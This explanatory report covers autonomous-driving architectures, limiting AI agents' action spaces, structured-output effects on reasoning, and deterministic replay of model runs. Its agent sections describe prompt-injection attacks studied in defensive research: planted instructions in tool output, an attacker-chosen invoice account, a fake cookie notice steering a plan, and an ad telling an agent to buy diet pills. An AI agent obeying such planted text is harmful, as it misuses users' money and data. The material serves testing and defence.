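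If end-to-end systems keep improving with more data, their lead should grow, because a hand-written planner does not learn. The evidence that they keep improving is mixed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports that in earlier studies, more data steadily improved open-loop scores while closed-loop gains levelled off. In its own experiments, however, planners that refine a random path made better use of extra data. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that developers cannot just add data and hope that errors go away, and that the architecture itself has to support a safety case.

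Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, argues that engineers should divide a driving system into components and assign each job to the kind of component that does it best. Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions* gives the example of ChatGPT, which answers a long multiplication by writing and running a short program instead of relying on the language model's own arithmetic. Like Tesla and Wayve, Mobileye has a commercial interest in the design it defends.

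### Waymo's hybrid

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a robotaxi design that keeps parts of both approaches. One component combines camera, laser and radar data into objects and learned features. A second, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses both components' outputs to forecast traffic, draw maps and generate paths for the car.

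The components of Waymo's driving system exchange learned features, and during training the error signal passes through the whole system, as in an end-to-end model. The system also outputs explicit representations of objects and road elements. Waymo uses these to check the car's decisions while it drives, to run large simulations efficiently and to score behaviour during training. A separate onboard layer verifies each path before the car follows it.

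Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) reports that the company started with many specialized models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and found the resulting "modular spaghetti" impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models. It rejects a single network that maps pixels to steering because people could not easily understand the network's decisions. A validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

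This layer reduces the problem of outputs that the planner does not use, because it checks the path itself against the objects. It can reject a path through a pedestrian however the planner arrived at it. The layer resembles runtime assurance, but Waymo describes its monitor as AI-based, so it needs much of the same testing as the system it monitors. The December post also lists signals for validating paths among the decoder's outputs. If the layer relies on them, a perception error could cause errors in both the planner and the check. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes or how the car performs without it.

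Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Waymo has not published the comparison behind Thirumalai's statement.

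The independent study of Waymo's crash rate evaluated the whole service. The cars had several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and years of road data, all of which could affect the crash rate. To measure the value of the architecture, someone would have to change only the architecture and keep the car, sensors, maps and training data the same, as Look did with a single planner in a simulator.

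## What is gained and lost by limiting the actions an AI system can take?

A system that can choose only from a short list of well-defined actions is easier to test, because some failures become impossible whatever its model outputs. The effect on task success varies widely. Baya, a web assistant that writes its whole program in advance, completed more tasks than less restricted systems, but a similar design completed none on a benchmark where the necessary steps become clear only during the task.

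### How many cases does a tester face?

An action space is the set of actions a system can take. Suppose an assistant has ten permitted calls, such as "search products" and "add to cart", and makes five calls in a row. It can make 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, different sequences of calls, and a computer can try them all on a mock website. An assistant that writes free-form code has far more options. A program of only 100 tokens could be any of about 10<sup>470</sup> strings. Most of those are not valid programs, but even if only one in 10<sup>400</sup> were, 10<sup>70</sup> would remain.

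The figure of 100,000 leaves out the arguments, the values passed with each call. If every call also takes one of 20 product codes, there are 200 options at each step and 320 billion sequences. A free-text argument, such as the body of an email, has no practical limit on its possible values. So a tester usually can't run every case, even when the system has only ten calls to choose from.

Typed calls still help, because software can check each one before it runs and reject, for example, a quantity that isn't a whole number or an order for a product that is out of stock. The tester can also prove that some actions are impossible. If none of the ten calls can delete an account, no sequence of them can, however badly the model behaves. The tester must then check the ordinary code behind each call to make sure it does only what its description states.

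Testers can test such limits without waiting for the model to misbehave. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) inserted an attacker's tool call directly into each run, just after the agent's first legitimate call, and recorded whether the surrounding software blocked it. The result does not depend on how easily an attacker can fool a particular model.

### Compile-then-execute, step by step

Baya's action space is a catalogue of website operations. Chow and colleagues gave each operation a four-part contract, and a tester can check each part.

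| Part of the contract | What it states | Example: product search |
|---|---|---|
| Type signature | What goes in and what comes out | Takes text and returns a list of products with names, prices and stock status |
| Preconditions | What must be true before the call | The search text is not empty, and the login is valid if the catalogue requires one |
| Postconditions | What the call returns and changes | Returns matches in order of relevance and changes nothing on the site |
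| Error conditions | How the call can fail | Reports a login error, or returns an empty list if nothing matches |

An operation can work through the website's own programming interface or through an automated browser. Both versions have to meet the same contract, so the program that calls them can use either without changes.

Each task then goes through four steps:

1. A coding agent receives the user's request and the catalogue. It has no access to the network, the website or any passwords. One site's full documentation runs to 1.8 megabytes, so the agent searches a compact index and opens the details of only the operations it needs.
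2. The agent writes a Python program and a set of tests, and runs the tests on mocks.
3. A separate process, which has the login details, runs the program on the live site.
4. If the program fails, the agent receives a short error message and revises the program, up to three times.

The last step handles mistakes that no mock could reveal. For example, the documentation for a shop's wishlist describes the quantity as optional, but the live site returns an error without it. The program stops and reports the error, which is the only behavior the tests can check here, and the agent then adds the quantity and tries again. The error message may name a missing field, but it must not contain product descriptions, reviews or anything else that an attacker could have written.

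Some programs need a language model while they run, for instance to find reviewers who complain that a headphone's ear cups are too small. That model has no tools and can only return a value to the program. It was rarely needed. In 616 of 627 runs, no language model read content from the site, so only ordinary code interacted with the live site.

### What the restrictions did to Baya's results

Baya completed 77.8% of its benchmark tasks. A reactive (ReAct) agent completed 66.7% with the same catalogue and a browser, and 55.1% with only a browser. The catalogue and the advance planning therefore each seem to have added between 11 and 12 percentage points. Chow and colleagues suggest that focused operations are easier to use than general clicking and typing, and that language models are good at writing code.

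An earlier version of Baya wrote its plan as structured data (JSON), which a fixed engine carried out using a small set of operations for filtering, looping and branching. It took 82 seconds per task, compared with 327 for the Python version, and cost about the same. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average success across the four sites was 66.9%, compared with 82.4% for the Python version. The gap was widest on the two shopping sites, where programs have to page through results, rank them and build complicated requests. So limiting the website operations did no harm on average, but limiting the language of the plan reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly a fifth.

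The benefit of the restrictions also depended on the model. Baya took no steps towards the attacker's goal in any of the 84 tests with planted instructions, while the reactive agents took such steps in up to 52.8% of tests, depending on the model and site. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, the reactive agent with the catalogue also resisted every attack, and it completed 91.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 61.1% for Baya. The restriction therefore lowered task success there without any measured gain in security.

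Chow and colleagues built the catalogues by hand. Automating that work would save labour, but an agent that explores a website to discover its operations would read pages that attackers can edit. An instruction planted there could end up in the catalogue that Baya relies on.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Compile-then-execute cannot handle tasks whose steps are written in the data, but Baya's benchmark contains no such tasks. According to an earlier analysis, an ordinary program could complete 81% of the benchmark's tasks. The other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, but they didn't need any new operations.

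*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of the opposite kind. Its 60 tasks, in shopping, software development and daily life, take about seven steps each, and all of them require the agent to revise its plan and follow helpful instructions it meets on the way. Designs that rely on an initial plan did much worse on it. One of these, an earlier compile-then-execute system called CaMeL, completed no tasks with any model, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). No attacks on CaMeL succeeded either, but that means little because it completed no tasks.

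The zero result may overstate the limits of planning. *AutoDojo* classifies 18 of the same 60 requests as fully specified and 30 as missing only a value, which a prepared program could in principle look up. Only 12 leave the action itself open. CaMeL also needs extensive security policies for each group of tasks, and unsuitable policies could block tasks that a fixed plan could complete.

Even a fully specified task can need a new plan if the agent's environment changes. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent whose plan relies on an outdated web service. The agent needs to read the new documentation, switch to another address and interpret the replies differently. If it has to follow the original plan, it may repeat the failing call indefinitely. A fixed plan causes the same difficulty when fixing software, because each repair changes what fails next.

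Allowing repairs after a failure solves only part of this problem. *Kaer* (2026) describes a team of agents that makes a new plan when a subtask fails. The team solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with each of two models. The other six typically required information available only during the run, such as where some data was stored. In some cases, the first plan left out a data source but every subtask reported success, so the system never replanned. Baya has the same limitation because it also revises a program only after an observable failure.

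Planning ahead is harder still when the actions are mouse clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, whereas a call to send an email has a clear meaning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote a complete program without seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark with typed calls. About half of each plan was fallback code that did not run. At best, the design kept 57% of the performance of leading models, though it improved the results of some smaller open models by up to 19%.

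### Checking where the data goes

An attacker can still exploit a fixed plan through the data it handles. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an assistant that reads an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The assistant follows the steps the user wanted, but if an attacker chose the account number on the invoice, the attacker gets the money.

Their system, SPA, labels every value with how secret and how trusted it is. A result that depends on several values is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trusted as the least trusted. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted. Each tool has a maximum secrecy and a minimum trust level for its inputs. Before any tool runs, a checker follows the labels through the whole plan and rejects the plan if a value would break a tool's limits. The checker also examines decisions, so if an untrusted email determines whether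 a payment goes ahead, the payment fails the check even if the account number is trusted.

This check covers every value that a tool might return, so it gives far more assurance than a set of sample runs. It also rejects a lot of legitimate work. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks. SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks without the data checks and 29.0% with them. The checker rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required more trusted input. Many ordinary tasks require passing data this way. Paying a bill, for example, means using details that someone else wrote.

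The data checks added little measured security, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. Attackers succeeded in 4 of 949 runs without the checks and in none with them. However, the attack in these tests mainly plants instructions in tool output, so it is a weak test of the threats the checks are meant to stop, such as the altered invoice.

These results are consistent with Baya's, because the data checks caused the fall from 53.0% to 29.0% and Baya does not have them. The two systems also differ in other ways that affect their scores.

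| | Baya | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the plan | Python | JSON with six kinds of step and no arithmetic |
| Repairs after a failure | Up to three | None |
| Untrusted data as an argument | Allowed | Blocked if the tool requires more trusted input |
| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 nano, a small model |
| Basis for comparison | Agents that choose one action at a time | SPA without the data checks |

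Chow and colleagues' comparison suggests that the plan language matters a good deal, but nobody has changed these features one at a time on the same tasks.

Data checks can also raise task success if the agent gets a chance to correct itself. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call as the agent makes it. In one task, a user wants to buy the same shirt again, but an advertisement in an email includes an instruction to buy diet pills too. A rule requires the product code to come from the user's order history. If the agent tries to buy the pills, the software blocks the call and returns a message identifying the broken rule and the records the agent may use. Across four benchmarks, this method reduced attackers' success rate from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task success by up to 12.7%.

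The rules were specific to each task, though. The researchers wrote some by hand, had a language model draft the others from the users' requests, and checked the drafts. A rule that the shirt must come from the order history gives the agent part of the correct answer, so some of the improvement may come from that hint. A company would also need a reliable way to produce such rules for new requests.

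### Action shields in reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions during training, and a shield blocks them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common forms. If the system picks from a list of actions, the shield masks the unsafe ones. If it picks a number, such as a steering angle, the shield can move the number into the safe range. Runtime monitors in aircraft and cars work similarly, but a shield can also operate throughout training.

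A shield assigns to each state s a set of allowed actions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner takes its chosen action if the shield allows it, and otherwise takes the allowed action it rates highest.

A tester can check the shield instead of the learned behaviour. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 squares and has four possible moves on each. The shield allows or blocks each of the 400 combinations of square and move, and a tester can examine them all. A learned policy that assigns one move to each square could be any of 4<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>60</sup>) possibilities.

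To build a shield, designers need a model of the agent's surroundings that lets them calculate the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding in a simulated world where an agent can slip into lava. The shield blocked actions whose risk exceeded 1% in one version and 0.1% in another, which kept the agent some distance from the lava. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely broke the safety rule, while an unshielded agent took longer to earn a reasonable reward and kept breaking the rule throughout training.

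The results are less clear when the system has to learn the risks too. A learner that never tries a forbidden action can't discover that the action was safe, so a cautious shield may remain too strict. An inaccurate model can also make a shield fail. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a hard shield, which excludes actions with a high predicted risk, with a softer version. The two performed similarly in most simulations. The hard shield sometimes made behaviour slightly safer, occasionally with a small loss of reward. With a simulated running robot, the hard shield led to the highest reward but less safe behaviour, probably because its risk predictions were poor in that simulation.

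### Does a fixed output format harm reasoning?

A model has to write a typed call in a format that software can read, usually JSON, which gives each value a field name. Developers can enforce the format with constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. A test program can then read the answer from its named field instead of searching the text for it.

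Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that requiring a model to answer in a fixed format could make it less accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in free text, 74.7% when asked for JSON without specified fields, and 49.3% when the fields were specified, although almost all its answers in that last case were readable. On another task, joining the last letters of four names, the same model in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, a strict format often helped, perhaps because it ruled out answers that were not among the options.

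Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair because one of the JSON prompts didn't mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company, .txt, develops software for structured output. With better prompts and Llama 3 8B, he found that structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

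Kurt also rescored one set of free-text answers from the original study. A strict pattern-matching rule marked 35% of them correct, the language model the study used to extract answers marked 57%, and a more flexible rule marked 61%. The answers were identical, so the whole difference came from the test oracle, a source of error that a fixed answer format removes.

Two later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats.

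| Condition | Outputs in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from asking models to use a format. Three of the four closed models in the study lost little or nothing when asked, so the loss is not inevitable. Enforcing the format with software could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 percentage points when the software enforced the XML format, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This did not happen with JSON.

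Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that enforcement cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The model must have finished its reasoning, the prompt must be the same, and the format must allow the correct answer. Suppose that the answer is a whole number, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 and puts 0.2 on outputs that are not whole numbers. Excluding those leaves a total of 0.8, and the probability of the correct answer rises to

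0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

In experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, restricting answers to the right type or length improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The proof does not cover limits on the reasoning itself, and forcing one model to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

The studies disagree about enforcement partly because they score answers differently. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in a broken format, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it. Enforcement prevents broken formats, so it looks better under the second rule, which is also more relevant to an agent whose output goes straight to a tool.

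Both studies support letting the model reason freely and formatting only the result. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to reformat a free-text answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the process used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that adds fewer than 15 tokens by switching to the fixed format near the end of a single response.

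### Harmful choices among permitted actions

An AI system can stay within limits on its format and actions and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models held to a rigid format may produce a wrong answer that passes a format check. In one of Summers and colleagues' examples, a user asks for Joyce's medical records, and the agent can't find them and returns Jake's instead. The agent's call is well formed and permitted, and no attacker is involved.

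Actions that are harmless alone can also do harm in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Ten types of action form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Muruaga's software keeps a record of the session and blocks combinations on a prohibited list. In AgentDojo tests with inserted attacks, it reduced data theft from 75–100% to zero. This protection is guaranteed only if the list is complete, and a legitimate task may need a blocked combination. Task success was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another.

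Muruaga also required each action to fit the user's declared task, which cut the success rate of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The design does not guarantee that a permitted action that fits the task is the right one.

An attacker can exploit that gap by influencing which branch of a plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's plans routinely included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site while still following its program. A reviewer who read the program beforehand would have seen nothing wrong with it. To find errors like this, a tester has to run the whole system on realistic and hostile pages and compare each outcome with what the user wanted. Rare errors will again require a very large number of runs.

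## Can a run of an AI system be repeated exactly, and at what price?

Developers can make a language model repeat its output exactly if they control the hardware and software that run it. In measurements, this took from about 5% more time to several times as much. Repeating an agent's run takes much less computation if developers play back the model's recorded answers instead of running the model again, but this tests only the parts of the agent outside the model.

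### Why testers want exact repetition

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 500 runs. A developer who wants to study the failure needs another 500 runs, on average, to see it again. After a repair, 500 clean runs would be weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired agent would have a 37% chance of producing them. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 1,500 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below one in 500.

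Deterministic replay means rerunning a recorded episode so that every step comes out identical. If a system deleted a file by mistake, a developer can replay the episode to reproduce the failure, then replay it with the repaired code to see whether the system still deletes the file in the same circumstances. The developer can also change one thing, such as a permission or a line of a prompt, and attribute any difference in the result to that change.

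Programmers have had tools for repeating a program's run exactly for years. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that Mozilla developed for large programs such as its Firefox browser. A processor mostly gives the same results for the same instructions and data, so rr records only what could differ. This includes everything the program receives from the operating system, such as file contents and network data, and the exact moment of each interruption. During replay, rr copies the recorded data into the program's memory at the same points as before, instead of opening the files again.

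Parts of a program that run at the same time can interfere with each other unpredictably, so rr runs only one of them at a time. Programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long as usual, but highly parallel ones slow down a great deal. The recordings can also be large, according to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019). A language model performs thousands of calculations in parallel, so replay tools for agents record the model's answers but not its internal steps.

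### What an agent recording has to contain

An agent's next step can depend on anything it has received so far, so a replay can diverge from the original run if the recording is missing any of that input.

| What to record | What may differ without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider may have changed the model behind the same name |
| Full prompts and tool definitions | The agent's code may put together a different prompt |
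| Sampling settings and random seed | The model may choose different words |
| Tool responses | A web page or database may have changed |
| Clock readings | Code that checks the date may take another branch |
| Order of events | Two tools may finish in a different order |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the seed, the number that starts a random sequence, does not guarantee that a run will repeat. It recommends recording both the sampling settings the tester requested and those the software sent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) similarly records both the model name requested and the one the provider reports.

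The replay software also has to match each stored response to the right request. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) returns a recorded result only after checking the request's content and its place in the sequence. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a code calculated from the whole request, and returns it when the agent makes an identical request. Its strict mode also identifies any step that reads the computer's clock directly, a common source of unrecorded input.

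### Testing a repair against a recorded failure

Playing back every recorded response reproduces a failure, but it can't show whether a repair to a tool works, because the tool never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids this problem with cut-point replay, in which the developer chooses some steps to run live and replays the rest from the recording.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The order tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a fix, the developer replays the model's recorded order and runs the new version of the tool on it. The test passes if the tool blocks the sale. If the tool's response also came from the recording, the test would show the original sale whatever the new code did.

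Chawla and Koul built tests from recordings of six failures, including an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In all six cases, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the repaired code. The researchers then checked how well the tests detected new faults by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison. The tests caught 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the changes they missed, 110 had no effect on the recorded case, so no test built from that recording could have caught them, and the other 31 altered details such as a status label.

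The method is limited because each recording covers only one input, as the 110 undetectable changes illustrate. A repair that blocks a sale of 1,000 shares could still let through a sale of 900. The examples were also small, and simple programs stood in for the language models.

Recording added only 23 microseconds per step, while a call to a small language model on a laptop took about three seconds. However, developers have to mark every step whose result could vary, and they have to record the failure again if the agent later calls the model a different number of times.

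### Comparing permissions on the same request

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) used replay to compare ways of limiting what an agent may do. Five small language models handled tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each of 128 scenarios, the model read content with a planted instruction, such as one to delete a file, then chose its next action. The test software saved that choice and submitted it to four permission systems, restoring the files and accounts to the same state each time.

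One system let the agent use any tool on any resource, while the other three allowed only the actions and resources that the task required. Under the first system, the agent carried out a harmful action in 8.9% of cases with the most resistant model and 37.8% with the least resistant. It carried out no harmful actions under the other three. None of the systems blocked a request that the task permitted.

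Hagverdiyev sent each system the same saved request, so any difference in the outcome comes from the permissions. Separate runs of the model might have sent one system a request to delete a file and another a harmless request to read it. The method also separates bad decisions by the model from actual harm. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, but only 1,649 succeeded even under broad permissions. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, and an ordinary before-and-after comparison might have credited the narrower permissions with stopping them.

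The comparison can't continue past a refusal, because the agent then receives an error message it would not have received under the broad permissions. Hagverdiyev let each model respond to the refusal but reported those results separately. The study did not check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly. A person also wrote the permissions for each scenario, and doing that for an assistant that takes any request would be a large job.

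Saving requests doesn't always make an estimate more precise. A simulation showed that separate runs would have estimated the difference about as accurately, because the narrower systems had no recorded harmful actions.

This kind of comparison does not require a repeatable model, because the model makes each decision only once. Testers who want to study the model's own decisions have to run it again, for example to find out how a new model would answer recorded conversations.

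### Why answers vary with sampling switched off

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so it should give the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

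The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens at the next two additions, so the total is 100. If the computer splits the sum into two halves, it gets

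(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

after rounding. The exact total is 101.2.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result was identical to the last bit. Many engineers had assumed that the order of additions varied because a GPU does many at once and they finish unpredictably, but the lab shows that this is not the main cause.

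The order of addition usually changes because of other users. A server handles several requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU, and batches are larger at busy times. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with one request in the batch, the software may split each sum between two processing units to keep both busy. With four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, so each unit adds the numbers in a single sequence. The numbers computed for the same prompt can therefore be rounded differently at quiet and busy times.

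Most of these differences are too small to change the answer. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a small difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token may then differ too, because the model chooses each one based on the text so far. For an agent, the result can be a different action. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the batch altered the model's choice of tool call in 2 of 188 queries.

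### Adding in the same order every time

Batch invariance means that a request gets bit-identical results no matter which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Three kinds of operation needed new kernels because they involve long sums.

One of these operations, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. For 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide the work into four pieces of 250 to occupy four processing units, and into a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, so it divides the same work into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many units are free. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

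SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, soon added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials of one test prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. SGLang can also repeat answers at temperatures above zero. It calculates each random choice from the request's seed, so the same seed gives the same choices.

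A kernel with a fixed method can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. Engineers also have to write and maintain a second set of kernels. Because one kernel processes the whole batch, requests that don't need repeatable output slow down too.

### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, keep the ordinary kernels and correct the occasional difference. They found that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, so most of the fast output is already right. Their system, LLM-42, works in four steps:

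1. Starting from a confirmed token, the model writes several more with the ordinary, fast kernels.
2. A checking pass runs the same model over those tokens again. It always processes the same number of tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order.
3. If the checking pass chooses the same tokens, the server sends them to the user.
4. If it chooses a different token at some point, the server keeps the matching tokens and the checker's replacement, discards the rest, and continues from there.

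The checking pass is fast because it can process all the tokens at once, whereas the model generates them one at a time. It also replaces the intermediate results the model stored while generating, so small differences in them can't affect later tokens. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check.

Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently, but the server throws away more work when it finds a difference. In one test, the server had to generate 6.8% more tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46.4% more when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues used the GPU more efficiently and threw away less work by checking short stretches from several requests together.

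### Keeping every batch the same size

Many kernels that lack batch invariance have a weaker property called position invariance. A request gets the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep the batch size fixed in their system, CoRun.

CoRun processes each user's prompt alone, so other prompts can't affect it. It then generates the answers in batches with 256 places. If only 100 requests are active, it fills the other 156 places with dummy entries and ignores their results. For the few operations whose results depend on a request's place in the batch, CoRun uses slower versions with a fixed order. It also ties each sequence of random numbers to a request instead of a place, so a request keeps the same sequence if it moves within the batch.

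The researchers proved that this gives identical output as long as the kernels have the assumed properties. They also tested it on 32 prompts for each of three models, with answers of up to eight tokens. Those answers are short compared with the ones about Feynman, which first differed at the 103rd token. But the test also compared the exact probability of each chosen token, which can reveal a rounding difference long before the text changes.

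Qi and colleagues use a related method in BlockLock. One version pads prompts to standard lengths and keeps the number of requests in the batch fixed, but still processes the prompts together. Its guarantee is narrower than batch invariance because it holds when other users' prompts change between runs, but only if the number of requests in the batch stays the same.

### What repeatable output costs

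The studies used different models, GPUs and workloads, so the figures in this table are directly comparable only where the workload is the same.

| Workload | Method | Normal | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 26 seconds | 42 seconds (61.5% longer) |
| 256 requests, average of six tests | SGLang's deterministic mode | Varied with length | 34.35% longer |
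| 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | SGLang's deterministic mode | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
| 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | LLM-42 | 931 tokens a second | 911 tokens a second |
| One writing step for 32 requests | Batch-invariant kernels | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |
| One writing step for 32 requests | CoRun | 19.4 milliseconds | 32.6 milliseconds |
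| Batches of four requests, 64 tokens each | BlockLock, with padded prompts | 0.8–1.5 seconds | 5.4–6.9% longer |

Thinking Machines Lab's 61.5% slowdown and LMSYS's 34.35% come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure progress alone. Both used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but LMSYS's answers were 10 to 80 times as long. Thinking Machines Lab had also made little effort to optimize its kernels, and an earlier version was even slower, at 55 seconds. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

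A single request that needs repeatable output can slow down all the others in SGLang. With 10 ordinary requests, SGLang produced 845 tokens a second, and an 11th raised this to 931. When the 11th needed repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to 415, a loss of 55%. The equivalent loss for LLM-42 was 2%.

LLM-42's advantage shrinks as more requests need checking, and the evidence conflicts on whether it is still faster than other methods when all of them do. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues measured speed on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may need more corrections. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of its fast output with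 an 8-billion-parameter model, 24% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 45% with a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The last figure is perhaps higher because a rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses.

CoRun suits large test runs, in which every request needs repeatable output and the batch stays nearly full. Across three large models, it produced 15–324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. In one workload with long prompts and short answers, it was faster than the normal mode, because processing prompts separately let the server launch work on the GPU more quickly. It is a poor choice for a server with few active requests. With one active request and more than 64 places in the batch, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels.

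BlockLock's low figure also depends on the workload. Padding wastes little when prompts have similar lengths, but in a test using different software, it added 43.5% to the total time for one group of code-editing requests.

Repeatability can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model's parameters. If the two programs round differently, they compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this difference. Training went smoothly when both programs gave bit-identical results, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

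### When the hardware or software changes

None of these guarantees covers a change of GPU type or a new version of the software, because either can change the kernels and the order in which they add numbers. CoRun's guarantee also requires that the model be split across GPUs in the same way. A company that replaces its servers may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure from the previous year, even if it recorded every input.

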